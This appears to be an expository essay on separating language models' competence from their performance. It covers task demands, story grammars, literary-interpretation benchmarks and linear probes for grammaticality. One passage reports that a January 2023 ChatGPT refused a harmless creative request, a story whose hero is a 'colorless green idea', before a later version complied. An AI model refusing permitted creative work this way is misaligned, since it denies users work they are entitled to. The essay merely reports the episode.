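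A language model's errors might have excuses too, but they won't be quite the same ones. An attention head can give "rat" a high score however many words follow it, so nothing fades as it does in human memory. A network does have a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before it produces the next token. Several other obstacles lie outside the weights:

- Prompt format: the wording around a question can change the answer, and a few worked examples often improve it.
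- Tokenization: Mirchandani and colleagues raised models' scores on a set of abstract pattern puzzles by changing how the software split the puzzles into tokens.
- Context length: a model can take in only so much text at once, and anything beyond that has no effect on its output.
- Form of answer: *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) reports that a model's free answers did not always match its multiple-choice answers.
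- Sampling: a program that draws tokens at random will sometimes write "is" when the network favours "are".

### Fair comparisons

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to distinguish a lack of knowledge from obstacles to showing it. Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that people who compare humans with machines should do the same. Babies who drop their toys may know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects floating without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall.

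Removing an obstacle can also confirm that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the syntax of ASL.

Firestone's examples of fair comparison come mostly from image recognition. Some networks confidently labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels looked like bizarre mistakes, but the networks had to pick from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, the people chose the networks' labels more often than chance would predict.

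One failure survived this kind of scrutiny. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge relations between shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone found nothing in the images or the answer format that could explain the failure, since people and networks chose between the same two labels. He concluded that the networks lacked the ability. These networks are too old to be a guide to today's models, but the case shows that researchers can rule out other explanations for a failure.

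### Nested sentences, with and without examples

Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested Transformers on agreement in nested clauses. In a sentence like "The keys that the guard near the cabinets holds are old", the inner verb "holds" has to agree with "guard", and the outer verb "are" with "keys". The models did almost perfectly when the inner subject and verb were close together. With three more words between them, such as "near the cabinets", the models' accuracy fell below chance, while people did better. A score below chance suggests that the models were following the wrong noun rather than guessing.

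Lampinen (2023) objected that the people and the models had not taken the same test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) recount in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the bare sentences. Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started no better than chance on the hardest structures. If so, the human score measured what people can do after practice.

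Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of scoring machines against an inflated picture of human competence. Judging a model against an idealised grammar can lead to this mistake, because no actual speaker meets the grammar's standard on deeply nested sentences.

A harder problem is whether the examples in Lampinen's prompts revealed knowledge or supplied it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which researchers can bring out by prompting or by adjusting the model's activations, from absent ones, which require training. But a model can learn from its prompt with no change to its weights. A handful of examples can't teach English agreement from nothing, and copying their pattern wouldn't explain success at greater depths. The examples might still have shown the models which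 of several procedures to use. In that case the models had the right procedure available but did not apply it by default, which is less than most people mean by knowing a rule.

White and Arase (2026) showed that newer models still have trouble with distracting nouns in simpler sentences with a single relative clause.

### Task demands and the size of the model

If an obstacle has nothing to do with the knowledge being tested, it should do most harm to whoever has least capacity to spare. Young children often fail a complicated version of a task and pass a simple one, while older children pass both. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same pattern in 13 openly available base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested four abilities, each in a more and a less demanding way:

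| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of two answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability |
| Telling grammatical from ungrammatical | Ask which sentence is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

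For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the "demand gap" as a difference in log odds. If *p* is accuracy on the easier version and *q* accuracy on the harder one, then

gap = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − log[*q* / (1 − *q*)]

Suppose a small model scores 80 per cent on a task and 55 per cent on a more demanding version of it, while a large model scores 90 and 85 per cent. The differences in log odds, using natural logarithms, are about 1.19 for the small model and 0.46 for the large one, so the extra demand lowers the small model's performance more. For word prediction, the measure was the difference in the log probability of the correct word.

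The gap was significantly smaller in larger models for digit patterns, word prediction and grammaticality, though the grammaticality result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.046). It also shrank as a single model, OLMo 7B, was trained. Hu and Frank tested digit patterns and word prediction at ten stages of its training, and both abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding test.

One exception was the Pythia family, whose developers had used much less training data and where the gap stayed roughly flat. For grammaticality, Pythia and OLMo were near chance whenever Hu and Frank asked them a question, so those models could hardly show the effect. Results for the remaining ability, resisting a tempting answer, were not significant. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Larger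 models strongly preferred this kind of intuitive answer, so greater capacity doesn't always bring performance closer to the right answer.

White and Arase's small Gemma model fits Hu and Frank's pattern, but their larger models did better when asked questions, which complicates the idea that questions are the more demanding method. The demands of a test therefore depend on the model being tested. Researchers have to establish which method understates what each kind of model knows, and a higher score alone isn't enough to show this, because a method may also raise scores by drawing on other knowledge.

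### Two kinds of bias

Millière and Rathkopf generalise these cases into an account of anthropocentric bias, the habit of judging models by human standards without justifying them. They define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This avoids the word "knowledge", but the definition of competence depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal.

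Millière and Rathkopf call one form of the bias auxiliary oversight, which means taking every failure as proof that the competence is missing and overlooking other possible causes. Besides task demands, they say limits on computation can cause failures. Many models do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, because each new token allows another pass through the network. An experimental model called Huginn can run the same layers repeatedly before producing a word. Given a sentence about someone who makes lamps from glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because "the ____ were too big", it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more, although its weights hadn't changed.

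The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, is discounting a model's success because its method differs from ours. A person who says for this reason that a model can't really add has made the human method part of the definition of addition. Millière and Rathkopf think a method should count if it is general. A table of memorised sums doesn't count, since it is useless for new numbers, but an unfamiliar algorithm that works for all numbers does. This seems right for addition, where the standard of success doesn't depend on people. It is less clear for English grammar, if a grammar is supposed to describe what speakers have in their heads.

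### Passing without the knowledge

Researchers already knew about the opposite error, crediting a model with knowledge because it passed a test. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives the example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be separating worn vases from well-preserved ones in a collection where the forgeries happen to be worn.

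Language models have used shortcuts on tests and have memorised test examples. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early Transformer that did well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found that three simple shortcuts could largely explain its success. One was to accept a conclusion if its words also appeared in the premise. By this method, "The guard near the thief ran" implies "The thief ran". When McCoy and colleagues built items on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy dropped. In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard collection of examples for testing judgements of cause and effect.

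*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) separates formal competence, which is getting the form of a language right, from functional competence, which is using the language to do things in the world. Functional competence also draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and social understanding. People tend to assume that whoever writes well also thinks well, and that a system that reasons badly must be bad at language. Brain imaging and studies of patients count against both assumptions. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and do arithmetic. So a chatbot's well-formed argument is poor evidence that it reasons well, and a false but well-formed sentence is little reason to doubt its grammar.

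Mahowald and colleagues add that their "competence" isn't Chomsky's, because competence and performance are often difficult to separate in both models and people. A dispute over analogy puzzles illustrates the difficulty. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (The answer is MNQ.) The models did worse when Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet, which Lewis and Mitchell took as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models did badly without tools. The drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the models had relied on a shortcut, or that they could reason by analogy but failed at the counting.

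### Writing an answer and recognising one

Children often understand a form before they can produce it. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say the name. Adults can usually recognise a good solution more easily than they can write one. A model can show the same gap even when both tasks use a single set of probabilities.

Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.10 to the correct answer to a problem, 0.05 to the one wrong answer listed beside it on a multiple-choice test, and 0.30 to another wrong answer that isn't listed. A researcher who compares the two listed answers will find that the model gives the correct one a higher probability. But a program that always writes the model's most probable answer will write a wrong one, and a program that samples from the model's probabilities will write the correct one only a tenth of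 the time. A model can therefore pass the multiple-choice test without reliably writing the correct answer, because that would require the correct answer to be more probable than everything else the model could write, not just the listed wrong answer.

This arithmetic doesn't allow the opposite gap, in which a model produces the correct answer but fails to choose it from a list. If the correct answer is the most probable of all, it is also more probable than any listed rival. Yet West and colleagues (2024) found that models were better at producing answers than at choosing between them across a range of tasks. Hu and Frank suggest that the wrong options in that study were especially tempting. The study may also have measured choice differently, by listing the options in the prompt and asking the model to name one. The model then processes a different text, and the probability that it replies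 "B" need not follow from the probability that it writes out answer B.

The same competence might underlie a model's ability to write grammatical sentences and its ability to judge them, but neither matching scores on the two tasks nor the fact that a single network does both would establish this. Davies's idea of a common causal factor suggests a better test. A researcher could alter whatever represents the plural in "The keys to the cabinet". If one competence underlies both abilities, this should change both the verb the model writes and its judgment of a sentence that somebody else wrote. If only one of them changes, the model has at least partly separate knowledge for writing and for judging.

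### Can anything count against the excuse?

If someone credits a model with competence whenever it succeeds and blames performance whenever it fails, no result could refute their claim. Critics of language models can make the same mistake in reverse by attributing every success to a shortcut and every failure to a lack of competence. Millière and Rathkopf's phrase "under ideal conditions" doesn't help until someone specifies the conditions.

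Harding and Sharadin try to answer this by adapting an old philosophical analysis of human abilities, on which a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. In their version, a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which its output is reliably correct whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. For convenience, they call producing output directed at the task "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

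They propose a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the researcher changes something relevant to the task, and stay the same when she changes something irrelevant. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, and the same answer if "plus" replaces the sign. A model with instructions to say 57 whatever the question fails the first half of the test. One with instructions to pick a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second half, even if it happens to pick 57. The full procedure runs as follows:

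1. Decide what counts as success, and write many questions.
2. Put them to the model under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard outputs that fail a test for trying, which the researcher has registered beforehand.
4. If the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. Otherwise it doesn't.

This deals well with lucky guesses and memorised answers, but discarding outputs is risky. Suppose a model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun. It correctly writes "The keys are" but wrongly writes "The keys to the cabinet is". Changing "keys" to "key" in the longer phrase doesn't change the verb, so the model wasn't using the subject to choose the verb, and the researcher discards the error. If the only irrelevant change she tries on the short phrase is adding an adjective, the verb stays the same and she keeps "The keys are". The remaining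 outputs are all correct, and the model appears to know the rule. If she also counts adding "to the cabinet" as an irrelevant change, the verb changes, so she discards "The keys are" too and has nothing left to score.

Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions, so they would not accept the favourable verdict as it stands. A report that a model succeeds whenever it tries means little unless it also gives the share of outputs the researcher discarded and the kinds of question they came from.

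The phrase "at least one set of conditions" also makes it impossible to rule out an ability. One good prompt can establish it, but however many prompts fail, the next might work. A prompt might also succeed because it already contains the answer. If a script worked out each sum and wrote the result into the prompt, a model that can only copy would appear able to add. The test for trying would detect this if the researcher changed the numbers in the finished prompt, but not if she changed them before the script wrote it. Harding and Sharadin allow researchers to limit the conditions to those in which people will use the model, which gives a definite answer to a narrower question.

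The other reply to the charge is that whoever offers the excuse must justify it. Hu and Frank ask researchers to specify the extra demands that a test makes, and Harding and Sharadin ask for preregistration. Together these suggest a stricter rule, which requires researchers to name the obstacle before the test, explain why it isn't part of the ability, remove it, and predict which scores will rise and which won't. If the scores don't rise as predicted, the excuse fails.

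Webb and colleagues came close to this with the shuffled alphabets. They blamed the failures on counting, let a model write and run code, and reported that it could then solve the altered puzzles. That supports their explanation, although a model that can run code has gained more than the ability to count. A stricter test would supply only each letter's position in the new alphabet and leave the model to find the analogy. Lampinen's examples need a similar control, such as a prompt of the same length with no nested sentences. If that helped just as much, the models needed to be told what sort of task it was, not how nested sentences work.

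Some obstacles are inside the network, where changing the prompt will not reliably remove them. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its successes. They cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a small Transformer that learned modular addition, which is adding as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Early in training it memorised the sums it saw. It then developed a general method, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low while the memorised answers interfered, and rose once further training had removed them. The researchers could identify both the competence and the obstacle, but their network was small and did only one kind of arithmetic. It is much harder to analyse a chatbot in this way.

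## Testing accounts of how stories and poems are read

A listener expects a noun after the words "A big grey", and expects the rest of a fairy tale after hearing its opening. The linguist George Lakoff (1972), in *Structural Complexity in Fairy Tales*, took this similarity as a sign that people may know a "grammar" of stories somewhat as they know the grammar of English. Such a grammar would be a competence account in the linguist's sense, and it would be easier to test than Culler's conventions for reading literature because it would classify every text as a story or not a story.

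### Story grammars and their critics

Several psychologists wrote story grammars in the 1970s. Rumelhart (1975), in *Notes on a schema for stories*, presented one of the first, and Lang and Goldman (1992), in *Toward a Knowledge Representation for Simple Narratives*, reproduce its eleven rules. A very short story needs only these, slightly simplified:

- story → setting + episode
- setting → states
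- episode → event + reaction
- reaction → internal response + overt response
- internal response → emotion or desire
- overt response → action or attempts
- attempt → plan + application
- application → action + consequence

Here is an invented story with its parts:

| Text | Part |
|---|---|
| A doctor kept her medicines in a locked cabinet. | Setting |
| One night her son fell ill. | Event |
| She wanted to give him some medicine, | Internal response (desire) |
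| so she decided to break the lock. | Plan |
| She hit it with a hammer, | Action |
| and the cabinet opened. | Consequence |

The last three parts form an attempt. The attempt and the desire together form the doctor's reaction to the illness. Rumelhart added conditions on how neighbouring parts relate. For example, the event has to initiate the reaction, and the desire has to motivate the attempt. If the second sentence were "One night a vase fell over", the parts would still be of the right kinds and in the right order, but the event would not initiate the reaction. Another rule lets a whole episode serve as the event that starts a new one, so one story can contain another, much as one noun phrase can contain another.

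In *Remembrance of things parsed* (1977), Mandler and Johnson adapted this grammar to predict what people remember of a story. According to the review *From Aristotle to Gabriel*, an episode in their version has a beginning, a development and an ending, each causing the next. The development is either a simple reaction that causes an action, or a complex reaction that causes a "goal path", which is an attempt followed by an outcome. The doctor's story has a goal path but no ending, such as the boy getting better. In 1980 Johnson and Mandler added rules that let a storyteller leave out an ending or move a goal, as long as the listener can recover the full form.

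Black and Wilensky attacked the whole approach in 1979, arguing that the grammars failed to cover some acceptable stories and accepted texts that were not stories, such as descriptions of procedures. A case of the second kind is easy to construct. "A man had a kitchen tap. One day it began to drip. He wanted to stop it, so he decided to change the washer. He changed it, and the dripping stopped." This has the same parts as the doctor's story, but most people would call it a description of a repair. According to Black and Wilensky, it lacks a point, something that would interest a listener. Wilensky (1983), in *Story grammars versus story points*, added that story grammarians had made a category error by treating stories as textual objects, like sentences.

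Defenders replied that the critics had not given adequate evidence that the grammars failed. Frisch and Perlis (1981), in *A Re-Evaluation of Story Grammars*, also accused Black and Wilensky of misapplying formal language theory and relying on doubtful analogies with English grammar. Lang and Goldman conceded that Rumelhart's rules exclude too little and that his extra conditions are vague, but noted that the critics had mostly discussed stories more modern in style than the folk tales he wanted to describe.

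A defender can also say that the repair is a story, but a dull one. Having a point would then be a matter of acceptability, like being easy to follow, rather than part of the grammar. This reply is consistent, but the defender can then no longer use people's intuitions about what counts as a story as evidence, unless she can separate those intuitions from judgements of how interesting a text is.

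The other evidence came from memory tests, in which people recalled stories better when the stories had a goal path and followed the standard order. But Lichtenstein and Brewer found much the same pattern with videotapes of an actor pursuing a goal, such as setting up a slide projector. Viewers remembered actions that served the goal better than other actions, and they moved actions that had occurred out of order back to their usual place. These viewers hadn't been told a story, so the results may come from what people know about plans in general.

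Another way to test a story grammar is to use minimal pairs with a language model. The grammar predicts that "The end" should be more surprising to the model after "so she decided to break the lock" than after "and the cabinet opened". But a model could pass this test just from what it has learned about plans, so the test would also need descriptions of repairs and recipes for comparison.

Programmers used theories of stories long before language models existed. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recounts that around 1960 the linguist Joseph Grimes wrote a program that generated fairy tales. It drew at random from the 31 plot functions that the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp had identified, such as the hero leaving home, and put them in Propp's order. Grimes built that order into his program, but if a language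 model's stories follow a regular pattern, the model must have learned it from examples.

### Changing one thing in a fairy tale

Benzon looked for such patterns in early 2023 by giving ChatGPT a story and asking for the same story with one element changed. He took the idea from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, who had compared hundreds of myths in the four volumes of *Mythologiques* and described the systematic differences between them. Benzon could cause a transformation and see what else changed, while Lévi-Strauss could only infer transformations from existing myths. Benzon compared the old and new versions segment by segment in a table.

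Benzon started with a story ChatGPT had written, in which Princess Aurora calms a dragon by singing to it. He asked ChatGPT to rewrite it with a new hero and make any other necessary changes.

| New hero | How the hero deals with the dragon |
|---|---|
| Prince Henry the Eloquent | He calms it by talking to it. |
| Prince William the Lazy | He stays in his castle and gives his knights a potion against its flames, and they defeat it. |
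| Princess Aurora the Swift | She dodges its flames and defeats it herself, while the knights cheer. |
| Princess Aurora the Terrible | She defeats it by strength and determination. |

The last two stories started from the story about William, so ChatGPT had to take the victory away from the knights. Benzon thought it had learned a principle that a character's actions must suit the character's nature. The results suggest that the model did more than replace a name, particularly with William, where it invented a potion that let him save the kingdom without leaving home.

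But each new name includes the trait that the story then illustrates, and the instructions invited further changes. A simple association between "swift" and dodging, or "eloquent" and talking, would explain much of the table. Benzon couldn't tell whether the plot required the knights who follow Aurora the Swift or whether they were left over from the earlier story, and he said that finding out would take many more cases. He was also the only investigator and had no control condition. A better experiment would generate many stories for each change, include changes that shouldn't matter, such as the hero's hair colour, and ask people who don't know the hypothesis to code the results.

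The behaviour also depended on the version of ChatGPT. When Benzon asked for a hero who was a colorless green idea, the January 2023 version refused, on the grounds that such a thing has no properties to use in a story. A later version wrote a story, though it had to work around the problem.

### How well models read

Controlled studies have mostly measured how well models interpret texts. Close reading is a standard exercise in which literature students explain how the details of a passage contribute to its meaning. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,331 multiple-choice questions about close reading, made from a collection of 49 exam essays. The essays came from an introductory university course in classical literature, and the researchers left out those with grades below 80 per cent. GPT-4o extracted the students' answers, and another OpenAI model, o1-preview,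 wrote most of the wrong options.

There are three kinds of task. In the first, the model has to identify a stylistic device, find it in the passage, and choose its purpose and its effect on the reader. In one passage, for example, Medea asks King Creon, "how did you ever hurt me?" In the second, the model has to choose the historical, cultural or literary facts that matter most to the passage. In the third, it has to connect a device with one of those facts.

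Sui and colleagues tested 19 models from around 2024. The models' accuracy ranged from 49.7 to 69.7 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Microsoft's Phi-4, a fairly small model, did best. Three doctoral students in the humanities answered a subset of the questions and scored 61.5, 65.4 and 74.7 per cent.

Sui and colleagues report that people beat the models on 10 of the 11 types of question, but they used the best score among the three students for each type. Phi-4 beat the students' average on seven of the 11 types and was slightly ahead overall, with 69.7 per cent to the students' 65.6. Some of the human scores must also depend on very few questions, since the students scored 75, 0 and 0 per cent on the type that asks which device is most important. The evidence suggests that Phi-4 and the students did about equally well on this test, except perhaps in matching devices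 to contexts, where the students averaged 52.8 per cent and Phi-4 scored 37.9. The students may have been at a disadvantage, since two of them had trouble getting used to multiple-choice questions about literature.

The correct answers are interpretations that an instructor accepted, which is close to Culler's standard for a good reading. But they come from a single course, which taught students a template for writing about literature. The two students of Classics agreed with each other more than with the student of English. Fish would expect this, because he thought that communities of readers determine what a text means, but three people are too few to establish the pattern. Without understanding the passage, models may also recognise wrong options that another model wrote, a risk that Sui and colleagues acknowledge. Asking the same questions without the passage would measure how much this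 helps.

A team at Columbia University had GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarise unpublished short stories, which the models could not have seen before. The professional writers who supplied the stories judged the summaries. *Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026), an article from Columbia's engineering school, reports that all three models made factual errors about the story in more than half of the cases. They also had trouble with subtext, with being specific, and with stories told out of order.

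This design can measure whether a reader has understood what a particular writer meant, which a multiple-choice test can't. The writer is well placed to say whether a summary gets her story's events wrong, even though Culler and Fish would both deny that she has the last word on what it means. Melanie Subbiah, the paper's lead author, said that even the best model gave a reliable analysis only about half the time, whereas a trained human analyst would be consistently good. Young gives no human scores to support the claim about human analysts. The three models date from 2023, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the method would work as well with a new model and new stories.

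### Whether models follow a theory of reading

A high score on close reading doesn't show which theory of reading, if any, describes what a model does. Pichler and Pagel (2026), in *Evaluating Humanities Theory Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to test this directly by turning three theories into rules for judging statements about a text and checking whether models followed the rules without being told about them.

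One was Davidson's theory of meaning, which they reduced to judging whether statements about short newspaper articles were true. Another was David Lewis's account of truth in fiction, with three principles that Pichler and Pagel tested separately:

1. Whatever the story states is true in the story.
2. Whatever is true in the real world is true in the story.
3. Whatever people generally believed when the story was written is true in the story.

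The third theory came from the German critic Wolfgang Iser, who held that texts leave gaps for readers to fill. The doctor's story leaves out whether the medicine cured the boy, so by Iser's rule "The boy recovered" is "not articulated" rather than true or false.

Pichler and Pagel wrote 170 statements for Davidson and 60 for Iser. For Lewis, they wrote between 68 and 74 statements for each principle as applied to each of two German short stories, Arthur Schnitzler's *Amerika* and Wolfgang Borchert's *Das Brot*. Four models classified the statements, with and without an explanation of the theory in the prompt. Their performance was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

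| Rule | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.953 |
| Lewis, what the story states | 1.000 and 0.986 |
| Lewis, what is true in reality | 0.916 and 0.841 |
| Lewis, what people believed at the time | 0.905 and 0.868 |
| Iser's gaps | 0.752 and 0.783 |

Where there are two scores, the first is for Schnitzler's story and the second for Borchert's. A version of Google's Gemini Flash achieved all of these scores. Explaining Lewis's theory lowered the four models' average score from about 0.82 to 0.67 on Schnitzler and from 0.83 to 0.66 on Borchert. The average on the Davidson task was also higher without an explanation of the theory, at 0.833 against 0.778, although Pichler and Pagel state in their summary that the explanation helped.

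On the Iser task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored around 0.4 without the theory and almost zero with it. Random answers would get about a third of the statements right, so Claude probably failed to answer in the required form rather than misread the stories. Its score with the theory is therefore poor evidence about how it reads.

High scores on Lewis's first principle don't show that a model follows Lewis, because on almost every theory of fiction, what a reliable narrator states is true in the story. The useful cases are those where theories give different answers. Suppose a story comes from a time when everyone believed that the sun circles the earth. Lewis's second principle makes that belief false in the story, and his third makes it true. If a model without instructions consistently gave the answer that one principle implies across many such cases, it would be following that principle rather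 than the other. Pichler and Pagel cautiously conclude from their results that models do not consistently follow these theories unprompted and that apparent agreement may come from simpler regularities in the task.

Tests of this kind are still uncommon. Liu and colleagues survey work that applies theories of narrative to language models, and find that researchers use the theories to label texts, design systems and evaluate output. They list theoretical developments among the results, but recommend confirming or refuting theories as a direction for future research. Most of the work therefore takes the theory as given and treats a poor result as a fault in the model.

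### Does a language model prove structuralism right?

The literary scholar Leif Weatherby thinks the existence of language models already supports structuralism, the view that language is a system of signs whose meanings depend mainly on their relations to other signs. He defends this view in *Language Machines*, which Farrell (2025) reviews in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*. Most theories of meaning hold that words must connect, directly or indirectly, to things in the world. A language model learns only how pieces of text relate to one another, yet it produces coherent and even inventive language. Weatherby infers that language can generate meaning without reference to the world and without anyone's intention. He still gives intention a role in literature, because he thinks a model can produce poetry but only a person can write a poem.

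One of Farrell's readers, who had studied semiotics in Bologna when Umberto Eco taught there, objected that structuralists had already tried and failed to explain meaning without intentions. Even simple sentences, he argued, require a guess about what the speaker is trying to convey. When Mrs Malaprop says "epitaphs" for "epithets", a hearer who knows only the system of English signs will think of tombs. Weatherby could reply that a model can also make the correction, and that it has learned only from text. But people wrote that text with intentions, and other people responded to what they took those intentions to be. A model might have learned from that text to infer what speakers mean, so its success doesn't show that meaning is possible without such inferences.

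Weatherby's argument has another weakness. We should expect fluent models under any theory in which language contains patterns a machine can learn from text. Grammar as Chomsky describes it also leaves patterns in text, such as verbs that agree with distant subjects. To support structuralism over its rivals, Weatherby would need a prediction about models that follows only from structuralism.

### What would count against a theory of literary competence

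Culler's theory predicts that a reader who lacks the conventions will not produce interpretations that others accept. A model that read well without them would be a counterexample. To find one, researchers would have to test separately whether a model has the conventions and how well it reads. They could test for the convention about coherent metaphors by offering the model two interpretations of a new poem, only one of which makes the metaphors coherent. They could then ask experienced readers to judge the model's own interpretations of other new poems, mixed with interpretations by people. If the judges accepted the model's interpretations but the model had no preference for coherent metaphors, the convention would not be necessary for good reading. Culler could still maintain that people need it, but he would need evidence about people.

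*KRISTEVA* weakly suggests that a model may not need to know the critics' names for devices to recognise what the devices do. Phi-4 identified the type of device in 49.3 per cent of questions, but chose the right purpose in 67.5 per cent and the right effect in 75.6 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the wrong options may have been easier to reject in some types of question than in others.

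A model that had the conventions but still read badly would be evidence against a different claim, that the conventions are sufficient for reading well. Culler's defenders could blame something else, such as a poor understanding of the plot, but they would have to show that the model reads better once that problem is fixed.

All these tests face the difficulty that models learn from criticism as well as from literature. Culler's imagined newcomer had never encountered a poem, whereas a model's training text may contain a well-known poem, several scholarly articles about it and a study guide. Weatherby describes a chatbot that correctly summarised the famous philosophical work *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, but said that a colleague's much less famous book presents mathematics as socially constructed, a view the colleague does not hold. He suspects that the chatbot filled the gap with what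 people usually write on related topics. A good interpretation of a famous poem may likewise be a summary of what critics have written.

A model cannot repeat an existing interpretation of an unpublished text, such as those used in the Columbia study, but it can still repeat what critics tend to write about keys or locked doors. Changing the text can reveal this. If the last line of the three-line poem about the keys is changed to "are in the cabinet", the keys are locked inside the thing they open. A reader who took them to represent a way to learn a secret should then no longer conclude that anyone could have discovered the secret. A model that interprets both versions the same way is probably not applying the convention to the poem's words.

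Researchers could also train two small models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with literary criticism removed. If only the first preferred coherent metaphors, it would have learned the preference from criticism. This would fit Culler's observation that schools spend years teaching people to read literature. If both models did, poems and stories, or ordinary uses of metaphor, would have been enough to teach the preference.

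## What has been found inside models, and whether it matches the grammar

More than one procedure usually fits a model's behaviour, so researchers have to look at the weights and activations to work out which one the model uses.

An account of a mechanism describes its parts, what each one does, and the order in which they act. To produce "The keys to the cabinet are", parts of the network have to detect that "keys" is plural, carry this information to the position just before the verb, and use it to make "are" more probable than "is". The toy grammar for this sentence only requires a subject phrase and its verb to have the same number, without specifying any steps.

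The two accounts can therefore agree or conflict only if we add a claim about how they are connected. A modest claim is that the mechanism computes the relation the grammar describes. A network that copied the number of the first noun would not fit this claim, because it would write "In the drawers the key are hard to find". A stronger claim, which Evans and Davies tried to make precise, is that one component is used in all the cases the grammar covers with one rule. A network with a separate store for every noun might always produce the right verb, and so fit the modest claim, but it would not fit the stronger one.

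### A direction for grammaticality

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. Probes bear on Katzir's objection that the single number a model gives a string mixes grammaticality with likelihood. If a probe could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones regardless of their probability, the model's activations would contain information about grammaticality that the single number doesn't provide.

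Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested this in July on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They ran each sentence through a model and took the vector of activations in the last layer at the final punctuation mark. Then they averaged the vectors of the grammatical sentences (*μ*₁) and those of the ungrammatical ones (*μ*₀). The probe is the difference between the two averages:

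*θ* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, and a sentence with vector *x* counts as grammatical if *θ* · *x* > 0

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−2, −1) for ungrammatical ones. Then *θ* is (4, 2). The probe classifies a new sentence at (1, −1) as grammatical because it scores 4 − 2 = 2, and one at (−1, 1) as ungrammatical because it scores −4 + 2 = −2. A probe this simple can learn little grammar by itself, so if it works, its success is mostly due to the model.

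Li and Kim fitted the probe to sentences from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets of BLiMP, whose sentences are different and were constructed differently. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it did significantly better than probes fitted with shuffled labels, and by at least five points. By this measure, it succeeded on 13.4 per cent of the sets in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0 per cent in the largest, Qwen3-14B. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes classified only about two thirds of the English sentences correctly.

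The signal appears at the word where a sentence goes wrong, but not at the word before. A probe fitted to one kind of error often detects quite different kinds, especially in large models, although it is more accurate on the kind it was fitted to.

To find out whether the probe was only detecting probability, Li and Kim trained new probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their collection and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to associate low probability with grammaticality, and should have failed on ordinary sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model.

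Li and Kim also tested the probes for grammaticality on other properties that make a sentence sound good or bad, such as plausibility, truth, and how easily a reader can picture what it describes. The probes succeeded on these contrasts in 11.2 per cent of cases on average, compared with 55.9 per cent on grammatical contrasts. The signals therefore overlap a little, but when Li and Kim removed the shared part from *θ*, the probes detected grammaticality almost as well as before. Probes fitted to sensible sentences lost only about one point of accuracy on average when tested on nonsensical ones like Chomsky's "colourless green ideas".

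Probes fitted to English also worked to some extent on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. They did slightly worse than probes fitted to each of those languages in the two Llama models, and much worse in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so only some models develop much of a shared signal across languages.

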